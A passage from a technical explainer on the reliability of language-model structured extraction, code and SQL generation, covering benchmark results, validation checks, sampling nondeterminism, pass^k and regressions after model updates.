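The failures differ in severity. Leaving out a default size counts as a failure, but no customer would notice. GPT-OSS made the right decision for 98.7% of orders, so most of its 56 failures were in the details. Enforcing the schema did noticeably help Llama, one of the weaker models. With the schema only in the prompt, Llama produced valid output for 68.7% of orders and unsafely accepted 40, compared with 25 when the schema was enforced.

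The menu had only seven items, Li wrote the orders from templates, and all four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would perform in a real restaurant. Still, they show that schema validity cannot be used to rank models by safety, since all four had the same perfect score.

### The newest models

*ExtractBench Pro* tested systems as recent as November 2026 on 100 synthetic documents, each with its own schema. The documents contain rules, unusual definitions, diagrams and charts. The leading general models worked as coding agents, so they could reread pages and write programs to check their results. They had up to three hours per document.

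| System | Average F1 on values (%) | Documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 61 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 59 |
| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 92.7 | 56 |
| Gemini CLI with Argon | 61.8 | 40 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 86.8 | 34 |

Some systems rank differently by average score than by number of perfect documents. Argon completed more documents perfectly than Sonnet 5.5, but its average was 25 points lower. Failed, empty and late runs score zero, so several complete failures may have lowered Argon's average, while Sonnet made smaller mistakes in more documents.

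For 84 of the documents, at least one of the top three systems got everything right. But a company could not reach 84% just by running all three, because it would still have to work out which output was correct.

These results come from unusually hard documents. The benchmark's creators kept making tasks harder until few or none of their trial systems could complete them, and then tested some of the same systems. They ran each system once per document. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract.

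An earlier LlamaIndex benchmark, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), used more ordinary business documents. It shares only its name with Ferguson and colleagues' test. LlamaIndex's own product had the highest reported average F1, at 95.6%, compared with 93.6% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 87.1% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which read each document in a single call, fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those over 50 pages. It mostly left out whole records rather than misreading them. A schema check would not catch this, because a list of 400 of a company's 1,000 creditors still fits the schema.

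The datasheet task is one of the easier ones, and two models made no mistakes in Ye and Lin's small test. Judging by the documents in *ExtractBench Pro*, a datasheet extractor would probably begin to fail in cases such as when a footnote changes the meaning of a table or a limit appears only in a graph.

### Errors that a rule can catch

Ordinary code can reject wrong values that are impossible or implausible, but finding the plausible ones requires checking them against the datasheet.

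| Error | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Minimum temperature above the maximum | A rule that compares the two fields |
| 55 V instead of 5.5 V | A plausible range for this type of part |
| A part number that does not exist | A list of the manufacturer's parts |
| 7.2 V, a number found nowhere in the datasheet | A text search of the datasheet |
| 6.5 V instead of 5.5 V | The words around the number |
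| `false` when the datasheet does not mention RoHS | The whole datasheet |
| A part missing from a datasheet that covers several | A count of the parts in the datasheet |

Rules work best when the company already has reliable data to check against. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety policy, and asking the customer when a check fails instead of repairing the order automatically. A menu check would catch the classic burger with pineapple that Qwen accepted, but not the second avocado, because a customer can legitimately order two bowls with avocado. If the model also omits the peanut allergy, a rule that compares the dish with the recorded allergies will accept the satay noodles. With enforcement on, the four models made mistakes in recording allergies in 4.7% of all cases. A safety rule should therefore check the customer's own words, or use allergies entered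 in a separate form.

The datasheet extractor allows a similar check. Since `voltage_note` lists each limit with its type, code can compare the voltage field with the note and flag 6.5 V because it is listed there as an absolute maximum. This catches the error when the model reads the text correctly but copies the wrong number into the field. It doesn't help if the model also mislabels the limit in the note.

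Searching the source text for an extracted value is easy, but a match is only weak evidence that the value is right. In Gurram's test on 800 receipts, Claude Sonnet 5 got 49.0% of 13,859 fields right, according to an automatic scorer. The search located 60.7% of the values in the receipts, and accuracy was 35 points higher for these than for the rest, which works out to about 63% versus 28%. A check by three human annotators showed that the scorer was too strict, so the true figures are higher. Still, a located value can be wrong, as in the QV3318 example, where 6.5 V does appear in the datasheet.

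Short values are especially likely to match by accident, since a "2" may occur dozens of times on a page. Gurram therefore divides the strength of a match by the number of places where the value matches equally well, so a value with four equally good matches gets a quarter of the original strength.

The model's own confidence is another possible signal. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested two measures of it on an invoice benchmark with 55 fields, where leading models got 26% of the fields wrong. A correct field had a higher average token probability than a wrong one 70.5% of the time, and a higher stated confidence 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence did better on Gurram's receipts, at 84.5%, so its usefulness depends on the model and the documents. Neither measure can reveal a fault in the input. If a scan turns 5.5 into 6.5, the model can copy the wrong number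 with high confidence.

For the remaining errors, a person or program must compare the value with the passage it came from. This is faster if the extractor identifies the passage, but it often makes mistakes in doing so. In LlamaIndex's test on business documents, the best system scored 84.9% for the right value with the right page and 46.4% for the right value with the exact place on the page. The datasheet developer can ask the model to copy the supporting sentence word for word into the note, then have the program search the datasheet for it. A reviewer who sees "Absolute maximum input voltage: 6.5 V" next to a field called maximum operating voltage can spot the error without opening the PDF.

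## Writing code, queries and other formal languages

Code and database queries are easier to check than a datasheet record because a computer can run them, whereas no program can tell from the record alone whether 5.5 V is the right value. A compiler, which translates source code into a program, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A unit test calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A developer can also run a query on a test database, whose contents are known, and inspect the rows. Each of these checkers covers only part of what can go wrong. A compiler accepts any well-formed program, including one that does the wrong job, and a unit test covers only the inputs it contains.

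### A query that runs and returns the wrong rows

Suppose the company keeps its extracted datasheet records in a table called `parts` and its inventory in a table called `stock`, which has one row for each part in each warehouse. When a warehouse runs out of a part, its software deletes the row.

| Part | Rows in `stock` | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| QV3318 | Munich 40 | 40 |
| TS118 | Munich 80, Graz 70 | 150 |
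| MD52-A | Munich 500 | 500 |
| PL240 | none | 0 |

A buyer asks which parts have fewer than 100 units left. The answer should be the QV3318 and the PL240. A model writes this query in SQL, the standard database language:

```
SELECT p.part_number, SUM(s.quantity) AS units
FROM parts p
JOIN stock s ON s.part_number = p.part_number
GROUP BY p.part_number
HAVING SUM(s.quantity) < 100;
```

The database runs the query without an error and returns only the QV3318. `JOIN` keeps a part only if it has at least one matching row in `stock`, so the query drops the PL240, the part that most needs reordering.

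Changing `JOIN` to `LEFT JOIN`, which also keeps parts without a match, does not fix the result. The PL240's total is then NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. The comparison NULL < 100 does not count as true, so the last line removes the part again. The correct query also has to turn the missing total into zero:

```
SELECT p.part_number, COALESCE(SUM(s.quantity), 0) AS units
FROM parts p
LEFT JOIN stock s ON s.part_number = p.part_number
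GROUP BY p.part_number
HAVING COALESCE(SUM(s.quantity), 0) < 100;
```

All three versions return the same rows on a test database where every part is in stock somewhere, so the test reveals a difference only if someone thinks to include a sold-out part.

### How well current models write code and tests

Given a clear specification, the leading models of late 2026 usually write a correct function on the first attempt, even in specialised fields. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate stress and heat in structures. Each model attempted each of the 17 tasks five times. The models also wrote tests, and a test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every deliberately faulty one.

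| Model | Successful tests (%) | Correct functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6 | 78.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.8 | 68.2 |

Fable 5.1 wrote four more of the 85 functions correctly than GPT-6 Astra did, but its tests were much less reliable. Even Luna, which wrote the worst code, wrote better tests than any of the Claude models. A developer who lets a model write both the code and the tests should therefore check that the tests fail on a deliberately broken version of the program before trusting them.

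Model-written tests can also get worse when a program's code changes but its behaviour does not. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that tests generated after such changes covered less of the code and passed less often.

On larger jobs, models work as agents that explore a repository, edit files and run commands. SWE-bench tests this with real bug reports and feature requests, and accepts a solution if it passes hidden tests. The agent in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026), using GPT-5.4, solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder version. However, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits of the original SWE-bench, which found that many accepted solutions had leaked to the model or had passed only because the tests were weak. Removing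 those cases cut the success rates by more than half.

### Where to put the tests

Developers can write tests inside a function's description, elsewhere in the same file or in a separate file. Jacopin (2026) argues in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* that models produce better code when the tests are next to the code they check. Jacopin asked 12 models to write a priority queue, a standard data structure. In Python, the prompt placed tests inside the function descriptions, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Haiku kept them. In Rust, where tests have their own block, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all 28 tests. The smaller Haiku 4.5 kept all 28, and its code passed them.

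That comparison changes both the placement of the tests and the language, so it can't separate their effects. A follow-up in the paper's appendix used only Python, with three placements and 50 runs of each. Mistral Medium, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 kept every test in all three placements. Placement mattered only for RNJ-1, a small model that runs on a local computer, which usually kept 47% of the tests when they were inside function descriptions and none when they were elsewhere.

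The follow-up measured whether the models repeated the tests, not whether they wrote better code. Even in the Rust experiment, Jacopin calls the three Opus models' code correct but reports only that it compiled, since their replies contained no tests to run. Developers who use a strong model with Python can therefore put tests wherever they like. In any language, they should keep the master copy of the tests in a file the model cannot overwrite, so that the tests survive if the model drops them.

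### Text-to-SQL and its faulty answer keys

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in plain language into a database query. Demonstrations seem to help them only a little. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) gave models up to three hand-written pairs of questions and queries. GPT-4o's average score rose from 62.6 with no demonstrations to 63.3 with one, 63.8 with two and 64.7 with three. Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.9 points from its first demonstration. GPT-4o gained the most from its third, also 0.9 points, although the paper concludes that the benefit levels off after two.

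Such small gains make sense if a model can already write SQL and the demonstrations only show more of it. In the stock example, the model lacked the information that sold-out parts have no row in the database. Either a sentence in the prompt or a demonstration that handles a sold-out part correctly could supply it.

Fine-tuning can help far more than a few demonstrations. In *SQLoom* (2026), it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on Spider, a widely used SQL benchmark, from 62.9% to 88.7%. That was 13.4 points above the best general model prompted without demonstrations. Among the general models, reasoning models did worst, mostly because they reached the output limit before writing a final query, so their scores understate their ability to write SQL.

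Many benchmark answers are also wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts review two popular benchmarks with help from an AI agent. They found faults in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD Mini-Dev questions and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

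Like the stock query, the faulty reference queries often run without error. One question asked for weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swapped the two numbers and searched in Ukraine. Another question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query used a column that also counted kindergarten. A model that answered either question correctly could be marked wrong.

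To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 open-source systems. The relative change in scores ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from seventh place to first, with its score going from 62% to 81%. The experts had also clarified ambiguous questions, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Still, the old ranking was a poor guide to the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.32 between the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions. A company choosing a system would learn more from a few dozen questions about its own database, with reference queries that a second person has checked.

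### Rewording a coding task

*PromptResponse* (2026) presented the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark in five versions and ran each prompt ten times. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the two columns before it.

| Version of the prompt | Average pass rate (%) | Passed all ten runs (%) | Failed all ten runs (%) | Passed some runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
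| JSON | 90.1 | 79.9 | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| Markdown | 89.0 | 78.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Original | 88.6 | 75.0 | 3.7 | 21.3 |
| YAML | 87.3 | 73.2 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| "Tuned" | 74.8 | 63.4 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The first four versions differ by less than three points on average. But in ten runs of the original prompt, about one problem in five passed in some runs and failed in others, so a single run of each wording would be a poor comparison.

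Sensitivity probably depends on the difficulty of the task. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far a task description can change before the code goes wrong. For an original description t and reworded versions x, the distance to failure is:

Δ(t) = the smallest distance between t and any x on which the model fails

The method sorts the rewordings by distance and tries them in order until one fails. The distance to the first failure was shorter for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as running several processes at once. However, the four models tested (Gemini Pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B) are all several generations old.

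Different code is not necessarily worse. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases in prompts all changed the programs that models wrote, but it measured how similar the programs were, not whether they worked. In one of Jacopin's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six versions of the Rust program in ten runs, and all six passed every test.

Performance drops more when a rewording also removes information. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the detailed issue descriptions in 381 repository tasks with requests closer to what users write. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiMo V2.5 Pro's from 49.1% to 44.0%. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions lowered first-attempt success by 20–40% for models from the Qwen and CodeLlama families. Most of the resulting code still ran, so the flawed descriptions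 mostly led to wrong programs rather than error messages.

Rewording a prompt can also help check code when there is no answer key. One method in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) generates programs from several paraphrases of a request, runs them on random inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the request was ambiguous. *SPARK* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose among programs. Its rewritten prompts improved results in nearly all cases on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

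This check has two weaknesses. The models that rewrote the tasks for *SPARK* kept the meaning in only 96.4% of a sample of 500, so some disagreements will come from a changed question. Also, if every version of the stock query uses a plain `JOIN`, they will all return the same wrong answer.

### Common and rare formats

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 12 models on 18 formats, including data formats, web pages and languages for drawing diagrams. The models received no demonstrations. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 76.0%, and Qwen3-4B was the best open model at 67.0%. These scores combine several checks:

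- Text formats: 0.2 × (1 if the output parses, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × share of expected elements found
- Visual formats: 0.2 × (1 if the output renders, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × share of keywords found + 0.7 × share of visual checks passed

In the text generation tasks, the expected elements are mainly field names and their positions, so a record with a wrong voltage could still score 100%.

Scores varied widely by format. Most models scored above 90% when generating JSON, HTML, CSV, Markdown and YAML. The *StructEval* project page, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, lists average scores of 35.8% for TOML configuration files, 28.4% for converting charts into TikZ drawings and 18.9% for Mermaid diagrams.

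The University of Waterloo's press release *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* presented the 76% as the accuracy of "the most advanced models". GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models are much better at producing output that at least renders. SVG was one of the benchmark's hard formats, but in *SVG-Score* (2026), only 0.25% of Claude Sonnet 5's SVG drawings failed to render. For TikZ, *TikZilla* (2026) had nine experts rate GPT-5's output, and they gave it an average of 4.18 for following the description and 3.48 for matching the original figure.

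*3DCodeEdit* (2026) separates output that runs from output that is right. Models edited programs that generate 3D objects, following instructions on 312 tasks.

| Model | Released | Program runs and renders (%) | Passes every check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | 57.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 89.4 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 94.9 | 36.2 |
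| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 98.7 | 50.6 |

Accuracy has improved enormously, but the errors have also become harder to notice. About 97% of Sonnet 5.5's failures were programs that ran.

### A language the model has hardly seen

Demonstrations can help more when a model does not know the language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. They translated existing Python problems into both languages and ran each problem ten times. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the HumanEval problems in Python but only 7.6% in Gleam and 12.6% in MoonBit. On a harder set, no model exceeded 1.1% in either new language.

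Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. The researchers tried two ways of supplying the missing syntax. One added the five most similar functions from public Gleam or MoonBit code to the prompt. The other had GPT-4o mini plan the solution, search the official documentation for each step and summarise what it found.

The five demonstrations raised GPT-4o's HumanEval score in Gleam from 7.6% to 15.5%. The published odds ratio implies that they fixed 137 of 1,540 attempts and broke 16. Across all the models and problem sets, demonstrations reduced syntax errors by 15.4%, while documentation reduced them by 8.9%. Demonstrations also gave a higher pass rate than documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons. Five examples can show how to write a loop or a function, but they cannot cover a whole language. Further training on the little available code worked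 better, eventually raising scores on the hard problems above 25%.

Newer models were probably trained on more Gleam than GPT-4o was, so these scores will soon be out of date. The problem will remain for languages that companies keep private. Among well-known languages, the benefit of demonstrations varies. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that demonstrations and more detailed prompts clearly helped with Java but made little difference with Python.

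Specialised libraries have a similar problem because their commands change between versions. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested model-written code for quantum computers. When the version in the prompt matched the installed one, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first try 85% of the time and within three tries 88% of the time. The rates for GLM 4.7 Flash were 25% and 40%. Extra tries help only if a checker can identify a working program.

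### Filling in a form instead of writing a query

A developer can also avoid asking the model to write the unfamiliar language at all. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this idea with Joern, a tool that represents a program as a graph so that developers can search it for bugs. Joern has its own query language, which appears rarely in training data. The study compared three designs:

- **Direct query:** the model writes the query itself, with a syntax guide and examples in the prompt.
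- **JSON form:** the model fills in a small JSON object, and ordinary code turns it into a query.
- **Agent:** the model calls search tools for up to ten steps and then writes an answer.

Suppose a developer asks how the input of a function called `importRecord` reaches a call to `write`, which saves it to a file. The model would fill in the form like this:

```
{"query_type": "data_flow",
 "source": {"method": "importRecord", "kind": "parameter"},
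 "sink": {"name": "write", "kind": "call"},
 "output_columns": ["lineNumber"]}
```

Four open models attempted 20 tasks on two Java projects, three times each. In the table, "wrong" is the share of queries that ran but returned the wrong result, calculated as the share that ran minus the share that returned the correct result.

| Model | Direct: right (%) | Direct: wrong (%) | JSON: right (%) | JSON: wrong (%) | Agent: right (%) |
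|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 70.0 | 35.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |

The JSON form was the most accurate design for every model. Narasimhan suggests that it turns writing code into something closer to classification, because the model chooses among five query types and ten output columns and never has to get the syntax right. The results for Qwen 2.5 72B support this. With the form, it got nine more runs right out of 60, eight of them on questions about data flow, where the form has separate fields for the start and end points.

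The form also makes some failures visible. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by only five points, but its share of wrong results fell from 70% to 18%, because nearly half of its forms failed validation and produced an error instead. Forcing the format during generation would remove those errors, but some of the resulting valid forms would probably be wrong.

The comparison favours the JSON form because the code behind it covered every task in the benchmark, whereas real users will ask questions that nobody planned for. The poor result for agents is also unlikely to hold for current models, which are far better at using tools than Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. That result was partly due to strict scoring, since more lenient matching raised the Qwen 2.5 72B agent's score from 25% to 35%.

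The same design would prevent the error in the stock query. The model would return only this:

```
{"report": "low_stock", "below_units": 100}
```

A developer writes the `LEFT JOIN` behind that report once and tests it with a sold-out part. The model can still choose the wrong report or the wrong number, but the buyer can see both choices in plain words above the results. The form also needs a value such as "unsupported" for questions that no report answers, just as the voltage field permits null. Otherwise a buyer who asks which parts sold out in March might get today's low-stock list.

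## Repeat runs, model choice and model updates

The same prompt, schema and datasheet can produce different records. Random sampling and rounding change the output from run to run, and replacing the model also changes it. In each case, average accuracy may hardly change even though different records are wrong.

### Temperature

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a raw score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a setting called the temperature, T:

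P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the masked voltage example, the QV3318's field began with `5`, `6` or `null`, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Other temperatures change them as follows:

| Temperature | `5` | `6` | `null` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of zero the formula no longer works, so the software picks the most probable token. A low temperature makes the most common answer more frequent, whether or not it is right.

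Several current models do not accept a temperature setting, so users cannot turn off random sampling by setting it to 0. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed usually cannot remove the variation that arises in a vendor's servers. That variation also affects runs at temperature 0.

### Why temperature 0 may not repeat

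Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Horace He argues in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The batch size affects how the software splits each long sum among the cores of the GPU, the chip that runs the model, and this changes the order of additions. Batch size varies with how busy the service is, which a customer cannot control. A more common explanation is that the GPU's many parallel calculations finish in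 an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a harmless difference can lead to larger ones.

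The remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but it also slows generation. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after the developers improved one part of it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same remedy to SGLang, so developers who run open models can choose repeatability over speed. Users of a hosted model depend on the vendor to offer it.

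Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times each alongside varying other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. With two candidate tokens, a small shift in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by approximately:

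change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × shift

A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 percentage points. The pattern was similar on four types of chip and in all the models tested, though none had more than 12 billion parameters.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a tie. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the text continued differently. They ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B, which writes much shorter answers, it was 1.71 points. The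 competition has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is about three questions. On a 500-question test, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

A datasheet record is short, so repeat runs have less room to diverge, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the record, and runs can diverge there too. If the service reports token probabilities, the developer can check whether the two most likely first digits of the voltage are nearly tied. A clear lead for one digit is weaker evidence that repeat runs will agree when the model has reasoned first, because another run might reason its way to a different number.

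### How often every run succeeds

Because outputs vary, a developer needs to know how often a result would hold up over several runs. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If item i succeeds with probability pᵢ and there are N items:

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

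A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. The table compares three invented extraction systems, each 90% accurate on average.

| How the errors fall | pass^8 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every item is right 90% of the time | 43 | over 99.9 |
| 80% of items are always right, 20% are right half the time | 80 | 99.9 |
| 90% of items are always right, 10% are always wrong | 90 | 90 |

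The first result is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. In the last row, repeat runs give the same results, so pass^8 equals the average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that variation between items can only raise pass^k above the value calculated from the average alone.

The best system depends on whether its output can be checked reliably. If it can, for example with a good set of unit tests, the first system is excellent because one of its eight attempts will almost certainly pass. Otherwise, the third may be preferable because its failures are predictable.

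To estimate pass^k from n runs of an item, of which c succeed, *τ-bench* divides the number of all-successful groups of k runs by the number of possible groups:

estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If a voltage is right in nine of ten runs, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight runs are all correct, so the item contributes 0.20 to the average. *Bank-World* (2026) cautions that the average predicts new runs only if runs are independent and the set-up stays the same.

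A few runs also provide little evidence about any single item. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an item's true chance of success from the success rate observed in a limited number of attempts. A model that gives the correct voltage 90% of the time has a 43% chance of being right in all of eight runs, which would make it look perfectly reliable on that item.

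In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether the model had left the records in the right state.

| Model | Average over runs (%) | All 20 runs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
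| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on average, but Astra had more than twice as many tasks on which every run succeeded. Opus 5's successes were concentrated in tasks that it could do reliably. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, almost none would have had 20 successes. The agents had to talk to simulated customers, whose replies could also vary, so extraction from a fixed text should be more stable.

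Repeating a run also cannot correct an error that the model always makes. In one of the three task categories in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts, and the failures recurred. If a model reads a voltage from a datasheet correctly 90% of the time, taking the majority of three independent runs would raise its accuracy to 97%. But all three runs would agree on the wrong value if the model always misread the voltage in the same way.

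### Choosing a model for one task

A general benchmark averages over many tasks, and a company usually needs only one of them. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.4 by about one point overall, but on travel bookings GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% and Opus 5 scored 50.0%. Kimi-K3 had the highest score on retail tasks, at 82.2%, but scored 41.4% on a bank's internal IT support. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.6% on retail to 8.3% on car insurance.

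The schema and the prompt can change the ranking of models too. Verma found that models with similar rates of schema failure can break different rules. A prompt tuned on one model also gives that model an advantage. In a fair comparison, each model gets the same amount of prompt tuning on one set of datasheets, and all of them are then run on a second set.

Running the candidates on identical items makes the comparison more precise, because the items on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Suppose model A gets 184 of 200 voltages right and model B gets 178. The gap is three points in both of these invented cases:

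| | Only A right | Only B right | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 | 4 | 18% |
| Case 2 | 6 | 0 | 3% |

The last column treats each disagreement as equally likely to favor A or B. The evidence for A is weak in the first case, while in the second A avoids six of B's errors and makes no new ones.

With several runs per item, the developer can compare success counts instead of single outcomes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two set-ups by the size and direction of the change on each task. For the datasheet extractor, a model that moves ten parts from "sometimes" to "always" may be a better choice than one that solves two more parts once.

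### When an update breaks what used to work

A vendor's new version of a model is a special case of this comparison, because people may already rely on the old model's correct answers. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative-flip rate is the share of formerly correct items that this affects:

negative-flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

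Here is an invented update of the datasheet extractor, tested on 200 voltages:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| Old model wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but 12 of the 170 formerly correct voltages are now wrong, a negative-flip rate of 7.1%. An engineer who had learned which kinds of datasheet needed checking would now check some of the wrong ones.

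*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study tested five updates within model families on six benchmarks, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips | Negative-flip rate (%) |
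|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 32 of 657 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval (Python problems) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH (competition problems) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 | 24.7 |
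| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 | 29.3 |

A large gain in accuracy did not guarantee a low flip rate. But the multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss of real ability. The models answered without reasoning and got well under half the questions right, so some of the old model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu also ran each model only once per question, at temperature 0, so numerical rounding may have caused a few of the flips.

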